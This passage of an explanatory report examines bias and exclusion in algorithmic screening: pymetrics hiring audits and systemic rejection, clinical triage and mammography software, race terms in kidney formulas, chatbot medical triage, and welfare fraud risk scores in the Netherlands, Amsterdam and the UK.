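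Differences by gender alone were small, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. Results were worse for Black women when gender and race were combined. Adverse impact against them appeared in 8.5% of the positions with enough data, and half of all Black women in the data applied to at least one position where it appeared. Part of this comes from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups makes it more likely that one group will have a very high selection rate that the others fall short of.

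In the invented example, the warehouse and finance jobs cancel each other out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that they found roughly this pattern. But their figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation, because only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Most positions with large gaps were hidden among a much larger number with small ones.

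### How solid the job-level result is

With hundreds of tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. That is about four of the 82, so the result is hard to attribute to chance. Without the correction, 136 positions would have failed.

The sample is a bigger worry, because only 40% of applicants gave their race, and those who did may differ from the others. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted, since they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. For jobs outside the United States, the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark and may have no legal force.

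The study doesn't explain why the gaps arose. Players never give a name or show their face, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Bana guesses that how people play acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and a friend pointed out to her that someone at the poverty line may see risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees whose play the models are based on were not very diverse. A model adjusted to treat groups equally in one set of people may also stop doing so when a job attracts a different set of applicants.

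Adverse impact isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that its test is relevant to the job. The researchers had no data on how well the models predicted performance, so they couldn't tell whether the applicants who lost out were suitable or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. They also had data only on the software's recommendations, not on who was hired. If employers rejected the applicants the software marked down, the later stages started with an uneven pool. A position with a ratio of 0.84, the average for Black applicants, would fail overall if the ratio at the interview stage was below about 0.95.

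The data end in December 2022, before language models became common in CV screening, and cover only one vendor's games. They are of little use for estimating how large the gaps are in today's systems, but pooling could hide gaps in any of them. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The company had agreed not to control the findings. Its contract with the researchers allowed it to have any remedial steps described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

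### Rejected everywhere

Even if every position passed the fairness test, the same people could be rejected each time. Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation a person applies to turns them down. Kathleen Creel and other members of the pymetrics team had suggested in earlier work that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, could cause it. The market is concentrated, with more than 60 of the hundred largest American companies using HireVue by May 2023.

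At pymetrics, 42 models were each used by more than one employer, so applying to a second employer with the same model gave an applicant no new chance. More often, employers used different models but the same evidence, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were ill or had a poor internet connection would be judged on that performance by every pymetrics employer they applied to during that time.

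About 84% of applicants applied to only one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 people who applied to ten, 4%, or about 21 people, got none.

Even if the decisions were unrelated, some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated an independence baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, of people should be rejected by all three. At the overall average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would be rejected four times in a row, and about one in 6,000 would be rejected ten times in a row. Using the actual rate for each position, the researchers found that systemic rejection was above the baseline at every number of applications.

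Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same comparison on the fictitious applications from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, treating CVs with the same name and other key details as one applicant. Across all numbers of applications, the share of applicants rejected everywhere differed from the baseline by no more than chance would produce. Of those who applied to four jobs, for example, 28.9% heard nothing, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues think the contrast may mean that a central vendor causes the extra rejections.

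The comparison is weak because Kline and co-authors wrote their CVs to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences alone can produce repeated rejection. Suppose half of all applicants have a 75% chance of passing at any employer and half have a 25% chance. Each employer judges independently and passes 50% of applicants overall. The baseline predicts that 6% of people who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them, as will 0.1% of people who apply to ten. The true figures are 16% and 2.8%, even though the employers share no software.

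Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of quality, which affects the finding. The records show that one vendor's models give similar results for the same people. That matters even without a measure of quality, because each model is supposed to select the kind of worker a particular employer wants. The records can't show how many of the people rejected everywhere were suitable for a job they wanted, or how many would have done better with different vendors.

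### Would applying more widely help?

Most studies of hiring can't show how people would have fared in jobs they never applied to. A model gives the same answer every time it receives the same data, so pymetrics could score people for such jobs. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Every one of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

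Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also built a more realistic set of models for each person. It contained the models that person had faced, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew different numbers of models from each person's set and counted how many people failed every model drawn. The share who did fell below one in a thousand at 25 applications. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

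Twenty-five applications is an average, and people who pass the fewest models need more. If the person who passed only 52 models applied to 25 at random, they would have about a 6% chance of failing them all. They would need about 60 applications to bring that chance down to one in a thousand. Passing a model would only put their file in front of a recruiter, with no guarantee of an interview.

In the simulation, total exclusion looks unlikely for people who can apply very widely. Many people can't, because they need to live near their family, have one kind of training or can't spare the time. The simulation also covers only one vendor. Applicants can't tell from a job advert which software an employer uses, so they can't look for employers that use different software.

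### When a shared algorithm hurts and when it helps

If employers used different screening tools, one could hire a good applicant whom another had wrongly rejected. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that sharing one algorithm can make employers worse off too, even when it is more accurate than any recruiter.

Their argument involves two employers who each hire one person. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer, and a coin toss decides which employer chooses first. Each employer has its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates with errors that follow the Mallows model described earlier and puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. Both employers can instead use the same algorithm, which puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of an employer's hire.

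| | Other employer uses its recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each employer makes a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gets a hire of quality 1.236, slightly below the 1.241 they would have had with their own recruiters. An employer who chooses second from a shared ranking takes the next name, whereas a second recruiter reassesses the remaining candidates. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm, compared with 11.6% when the recruiters judge separately.

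In this small example the loss is tiny, and the trap exists only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best candidate first less than about 59% of the time, one of the employers would do better to keep its recruiter. At 61%, two employers who share the algorithm hire better people than two who don't. A shared algorithm can therefore be worth having if it is accurate enough, and how accurate it must be depends on how good the separate recruiters are and how independent their mistakes are.

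In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg extended the analysis to a market with many employers and applicants. They found that separate judgements usually select better people, as long as very large errors are rare, because a strong applicant whom one employer underrates will probably impress another. If very large errors are common, that advantage can disappear, because a weak applicant who applies widely enough will find an employer who greatly overrates them.

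They also found two ways applicants can gain from a shared algorithm. More of them get their first choice, because those who score well get offers from many employers and can choose among them. And people who submit huge numbers of applications lose their advantage. If each employer judges independently and accepts 10% of applicants, someone who applies to five has a 41% chance of at least one acceptance, and someone who applies to 50 has a 99.5% chance. If all the employers use one score and one cut-off, both have a 10% chance. This matters more now that people can buy tools that apply to hundreds of jobs for them.

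A shared algorithm can also reject the same people repeatedly. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer is not usually a serious wrong, because others may decide differently, but that it becomes one when the same quirk excludes a person from a wide range of opportunities. A standardised score is easier to defend, but only if someone has checked that it measures something relevant.

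An employer can't detect systemic rejection in its own records, because it doesn't know what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. Government agencies are badly placed to detect it too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EEOC's workforce data are anonymous totals that nobody can link across employers, and that the people rejected everywhere may not share a race, sex or age that discrimination law protects. Only the vendor is likely to hold one person's results from many employers, and pymetrics gave the researchers its data voluntarily.

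## What does clinical triage software change about which patients are seen?

Unlike an employer, a hospital often learns which patients its filter missed, because an untreated illness tends to get worse and bring the patient back. Some clinical software only changes the order in which doctors read scans. Other systems reduce the number of doctors who review a case, decide cases without a doctor seeing them, or control entry to a programme or waiting list.

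### Changing the order of the queue

The mildest triage tools look for an urgent condition, such as a bleed or a blocked artery in the brain, and move suspected cases up the radiologist's queue of scans waiting for a report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device category for them. Under federal regulations (eCFR), this software notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting but "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It is also not allowed to point to a specific spot on the image.

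To sell such a tool, a manufacturer has to show that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the time before a doctor opens the scans it prioritises. The required tests do not cover the patients it moves back in the queue.

The FDA has cleared dozens of these tools, and newer ones cover more conditions. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, describes one that checks for nine problems in the abdomen and pelvis, including a perforated bowel. In April 2026 the agency refused a petition to exempt triage software and three related device types from review before sale under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petitioner argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA replied that doctors may not know whether the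 software was right about a patient until it has contributed to a misdiagnosis. A radiologist who opens a scan may notice a bleed that the triage tool missed, but only after the patient has waited.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, who work at the FDA, used queueing theory to estimate how much time reordering saves some patients and costs others. In the simplest case, one radiologist finishes each scan before starting the next, and all scans take equally long on average:

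wait without software = ρS / (1 − ρ)

wait if flagged = ρS / (1 − f)

wait if not flagged = ρS / ((1 − f)(1 − ρ))

S is the average reading time, ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that incoming scans take up, and f is the share that flagged scans take up. The table applies these formulas to the researchers' figures for brain scans, with a reading time of 30 minutes and the average accuracy of FDA-cleared tools. The first tool looks for blocked arteries and the second for subdural bleeds, which collect under the brain's outer lining.

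| Average wait in minutes | No software | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, radiologist 80% busy | 120 | 25 | 126 |
| Two tools, radiologist 80% busy | 120 | 29 | 147 |
| Two tools, radiologist 95% busy | 570 | 37 | 730 |

With one tool, a patient whose blocked artery the software catches waits about an hour and a half less, and one whose blocked artery it misses waits six minutes more. This trade-off is worthwhile because the tool flags only about 6% of scans. Two tools together flag 23%, and in the busiest department patients whose scans aren't flagged wait an extra two hours and 40 minutes.

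Some of those patients are urgent too. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled what happens to patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which neither tool was designed to detect. In the model, these patients waited considerably longer than they would have without software, whichever of the other two conditions the hospital put first. A less precise tool for subdural bleeds would have helped them, because some of its false alarms would have moved them up the list. Hospitals therefore need to check waiting times for everyone in the queue, including patients with conditions the software isn't designed to detect. The researchers haven't tested their multi-tool model against hospital records, although an earlier version with one tool matched real data.

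### Whether the saved minutes reach patients

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review by Momin and co-authors of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the worklist cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, while software that only displayed an alert cut it by 7.6%. A radiologist can ignore an alert, but a reordered list puts the urgent scan next. How to protect patients whom the software wrongly moves down the list remains an open question in that literature.

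Triage software does not help every hospital. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reports on scans with a brain bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it. Radiologists caught 98.6% of bleeds on their own and 98.9% with the software, so accuracy had little room to improve. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies in which software alone caught 92% to 98.1% of bleeds.

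The evidence is better for strokes caused by a blocked artery, which doctors can treat by pulling out the clot. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals. The hospitals switched on the software at different times, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The software sent alerts to the stroke team's phones, usually within five minutes of the scan. Among 243 patients, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner when the software was on.

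The trial found no difference in how many patients could live independently afterwards. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a drop that seems too large for 11 minutes to explain and may partly reflect differences between the two groups of patients. The phone app also included the images and a group chat, so the alert may not account for all of the improvement. The trial counted only patients who had the clot removed, so its results would leave out anyone whose blockage the software missed and the team never treated.

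A Singapore hospital got far larger reductions when it reordered chest X-rays, but its software also drafted the reports. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival, then weeks later read the same X-rays with the drafted reports, in an order set by the software. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. It fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays, which the software put last, so faster report writing must explain much of the gain.

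The median time spent on a normal X-ray dropped from two minutes to 12 seconds. Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases but added one it had missed in only 3%. The software may often report findings that aren't there and rarely miss any, or radiologists may check the findings they are shown more carefully than they look for missed ones. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

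### One reader or two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers but takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to software-supported reading or the usual two readers.

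In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to score each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. The team wanted the scores to make radiologists look harder at risky mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on the rest.

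The table combines the results of *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

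| | With software | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the data are compatible with an increase of at most 18%.

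The two years of follow-up covered every woman regardless of her score, which largely avoids verification bias and makes these numbers stronger evidence than any study of hiring can offer.

The sensitivity gain needs careful interpretation, though. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other. Including these, doctors diagnosed roughly 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later, and finding those early can help, but others might never have caused trouble. The software group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, against 45 in the other group. About half of the increase was in high-grade ones, which are more likely to become dangerous.

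The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks and scores the radiologists saw. Sorting alone removes a reader, so it is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found. The increase probably came from the marks and scores, and a hospital that copied only the sorting might miss some cancers.

Lång and colleagues grouped the first 39,996 women in the software group by score. The 7% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers. Another 30 were among the 6,351 women with scores of 8 or 9, and only six were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Women with low scores could also be called back if they reported a lump or other symptom, which accounted for 114 of the 440 call-backs among those with scores of 1 to 9.

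The software is much worse at spotting the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening missed, the figure stayed at about 45%. Some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case no reader or software could have caught them.

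Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* says the result may not apply elsewhere because the trial used one software system and one type of machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not record race or ethnicity.

### Cases no doctor reads

If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 in that first group of women, radiologists would have done about two thirds less reading and missed six of the 244 cancers. In the trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, whereas rule-out software closes cases without a radiologist's review.

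ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The main safeguard is that such software closes only cases it rates as normal with high confidence. Louis Plesner and co-authors tested a commercial tool of this kind in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using specialists' readings as the reference. It cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal.

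Those ten were 1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but 8% of the ones the tool cleared. The original radiologists' reports missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays, so the software was much safer by that measure, though radiologists may have left out minor findings on purpose. The tool's cautious threshold also limited its use, because clearing 130 of 1,529 X-rays saves less than a tenth of the reading.

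Some hospitals in England use DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, to assess people whose family doctors urgently refer them with a possible skin cancer. The software examines a magnified photograph and can discharge patients with harmless spots before they see a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments, backed its use for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence.

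Makers of rule-out tools often quote the share of discharged patients who turn out to be healthy, which is almost always high when cancer is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the software discharges 500 patients, including five with cancer, then 99% of the discharged patients are cancer-free, but the software has missed 10% of the cancers. A hospital choosing between these tools needs to know the share of cancers each one misses.

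### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses more nursing support and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems have also used software to choose whom to enrol. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in *Science* of one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

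The software gave each patient a risk score based on insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, but did not prompt them about patients below the 55th.

Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients (an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8). The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, because cost is easy to measure and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software underestimated their need. The researchers thought that poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors were likely reasons for the lower spending.

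An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The fault was in choosing cost as the thing to predict, and it showed up only when the researchers compared the scores with how sick the patients were.

They then simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping Black patients just below the line with healthier White patients just above it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had closed only a small part of this gap. That fits the evidence from recruitment, since the doctors were choosing mainly among patients the score had flagged.

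Changing what the model predicted worked better. When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a score combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the gap in illness by 84%.

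The study changed how regulators and researchers look at health software. New York State's regulators wrote to the product's owner within days of publication, and a 2024 federal rule required health providers to look for discrimination in the tools they use to help make decisions about patients. Neither step shows whether a particular hospital's score predicts illness or spending, but the hospital can find out by comparing the health of patients who have the same score, as the researchers did.

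### A race term and the kidney waiting list

The bias in the care-management software came from the choice of target, while in kidney medicine the formula itself included race. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For years the standard formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.21 in a 1999 formula and by 1.16 in its 2009 successor. The developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

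In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once kidney function falls to 20 or below, or when dialysis begins. Suppose two patients had the same age, sex and creatinine, and the 2009 formula gave both a result of 18 before adjusting for race. The White patient qualified, but the formula multiplied the Black patient's result by 1.16 to get 20.9, so that patient had to wait. A Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to about 17.2 before waiting time began, which could take months or years. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney, so the delay kept counting against the patient throughout the process.

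Two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race in 2021, and the national transplant network banned race-based calculations for listing in 2022. Because a new formula alone would have helped only future patients, the network also ordered every kidney programme to search its records, starting in January 2023, for Black patients whose listing the old formulas had delayed. Programmes had a year to notify patients and apply to have their lost waiting time restored. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging about two years each, according to the Associated Press.

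Few organisations have repaired an upstream exclusion on this scale. It was possible because the old test results were still on file, the error was a single known multiplier, and one body controlled the national waiting list. The order covered only people on that list, so it came too late for those who had died and did not help patients whose doctors had not referred them because their kidneys looked too healthy.

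Fixing a formula also helps some patients at the expense of others, because the number of kidneys stays the same. Restoring two years of waiting time to one patient moves others down the list. The network judged that those patients had been benefiting from an error. That judgment is easier to defend here than in hiring, where nobody can say which applicant would have got the job.

### Language models at the front door

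A patient who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital is screened before any clinic knows they are ill. The dangerous mistake is under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is.

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and co-authors tested ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Its advice on borderline cases tended to become less urgent when a relative played down the symptoms. The 52% rate applies to one version under test conditions, because the cases were written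 with complete information and the developer can update the product at any time.

Users may leave out details that matter. Andrew Bean and co-authors ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or whatever they would normally use. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, no better than the control group. Newer models are far stronger than the 2024 models tested, but they still depend on what users tell them.

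Emergency departments are a more promising setting, because a nurse can collect the facts and the patient is already in the building. Dana Sax and co-authors (2023) studied 5.3 million emergency visits in northern California and found that the standard nurse-led scale identified only about two thirds of the patients who turned out to need urgent care. In a 2024 study by Christopher Williams and co-authors, GPT-4 read the notes from a sample of 500 pairs of emergency visits and picked the more urgent visit in 88% of pairs, compared with 86% for a doctor.

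Choosing between two patients is easier than placing one on a scale, and the test used past records, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a crowded waiting room. The EU's AI Act treats emergency triage as a high-risk use. A hospital that tries a language model for emergency triage can at least find the patients it ranked too low, because they are still waiting and staff can check on them. But if a chatbot wrongly tells someone at home to wait two days, no hospital has a record of the decision.

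## How do public authorities use risk scores to decide whose case is examined?

A high score in hospital triage gets a patient seen sooner, but in a benefits or tax office it gets a person investigated, delayed or moved into a group that receives less help. People with low scores usually get through without questions. An honest person the software flags may wait for rent money, search for old receipts or face an accusation of fraud.

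Authorities usually defend these scores by arguing that staff are scarce, that random checks would waste most of their time and that an official makes every decision. UK figures support the point about scarce staff. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that it overpaid £9.7 billion in 2025–26, or 6.0% of benefit spending outside the state pension. The office's head, Gareth Davies, thinks getting fraud and error below 1% is unfeasible under the current benefits system. No department can examine every claim closely, so it has to choose which ones to examine.

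### How checking creates its own evidence

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and the authority overpays 50 in each. Using a risk score, the authority inspects 400 people in the first district and 100 in the second. Inspectors find 20 overpayments in the first and 5 in the second, so the authority's records make the problem look four times as large in the first district.

If the authority trains its next model on these records and counts everyone it didn't check as honest, the model will rate people in the first district four times as risky (2% against 0.5%). If the authority trains the model only on people it checked, the rate is 5% in both districts. Unlike the feedback loop in recruitment, which hides good applicants, this one makes ordinary claimants look suspicious.

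Flagged people can also seem riskier because their files are checked more thoroughly. Benefit rules are complicated, and many honest people make small mistakes. If a full investigation finds a mistake in 20% of files and a routine check finds one in 5%, people flagged for full investigation will seem four times as risky as the rest, even if the software picked them at random. An official who knows that a file is labelled "high risk" may also search it for longer and read an ambiguous answer less generously.

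### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model to score each application's risk of being incorrect. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators.

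One indicator in the model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes, was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty found that this indicator gave non-citizens higher scores (DutchNews, 2021). Some press reports describe the indicator as dual nationality instead. The tax authority did keep records of second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. In 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

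Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why the scores were high, so they could not judge whether the suspicion they were investigating was reasonable. Families often stopped receiving payments while they tried to prove their case.

Small mistakes could then lead to large repayments, because for years the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't show that it had paid the last €200 of its own share of the costs could have to repay the full €12,000. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

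The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data in a way the regulator called discriminatory (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which broke privacy law in six ways (DutchNews, 2022).

The model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency, and the repayment rules applied however a family had been chosen. A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view in 2024. According to BTW Media, it blamed political pressure for tougher enforcement, rigid laws, suspicious officials and courts that upheld harsh results. A biased score would have done much less damage if the worst consequence had been a phone call. But the case gives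 little reason to trust human review as a safeguard, since a person handled the flagged files and courts heard the appeals. The compensation scheme has also cost the state billions of euros, far more than any saving in staff time.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had this history in mind when it built Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age and used 15 other pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. They chose a type of model that let staff see how much each item added to a score. According to the city's public register of algorithms, flagged applications went to an employee in the enforcement department. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

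The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, even though it wasn't given their identities. Other facts, such as how often a person has moved, can indirectly indicate their background.

The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, counting some past cases for more and others for less. Suppose investigators had found problems with 200 of 400 migrants (50%) and 180 of 600 other people (30%), or 38% overall. Each migrant with a problem would then count as 0.76 of a case, and each other person with a problem as 1.27 cases. With similar adjustments to the cases without problems, the rate in both groups becomes 38%. A model trained on the adjusted data is less likely to use stand-ins for migrant background.

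This worked in testing, and in 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and people of other nationalities. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported reporting on the pilot, attributes the decision to the remaining bias, including bias against women.

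*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the journalists tested the model. They could do this because the city gave them several versions of it and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

Reweighting can balance a model only on the groups and data its designers use. Live applicants may differ from the people caseworkers investigated in the past, and fixing one gap can open another. The pilot was also small for detecting such gaps. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people from a group of 1,600 that was half women, the split between men and women among those 100 would have had to reach about 60 to 40 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

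Amsterdam had limited staff and wanted to investigate fewer people. It tested the usual defence of risk scores more honestly than most authorities by comparing its model with what caseworkers already did, and the model did no better. If it had compared the model only with random checks, the city might well have kept it.

### Advance payments in the United Kingdom

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who can't wait may ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. It automatically pays most low-scoring requests the same day and sends high-scoring ones to an official.

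DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes safeguards that the Dutch system lacked. The official doesn't see the score or know that the model picked the case. DWP also mixes in a random sample of low-scoring requests, so the official can't assume that every file is suspicious. Checking this sample gives the department some evidence about people the model would have let through.

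Legitimate requests that the model flags take a median of one day longer to pay. Delays were once more serious, because officials paused a flagged claimant's whole Universal Credit claim during a check. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that this has stopped.

The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. DWP compared how often the model flagged people in each group and how often officials then refused the request. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

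| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Not a UK national | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model flagged them nearly three times as often, and those flags were correct little more than half as often. It flagged people aged 66 and over 49 times as often, but this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

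Nationality is harder to interpret. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, and those flags were no more likely to be correct. DWP counts this as an inconsistency, but a model that tracked risk perfectly could produce the same pattern if more of that group's requests were fraudulent, because the extra flags would find extra fraud at the same rate. Honest non-UK nationals would still be flagged more often. If the model flagged 1% of UK nationals' requests and one flag in five was correct for both groups, it would wrongly flag about 8 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and about 18 in every 1,000 from non-UK nationals.

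The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the authority was assured, based on confidential data from the department, that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is compatible with the figure of 2.27 because other information can stand in for nationality, as in Amsterdam.

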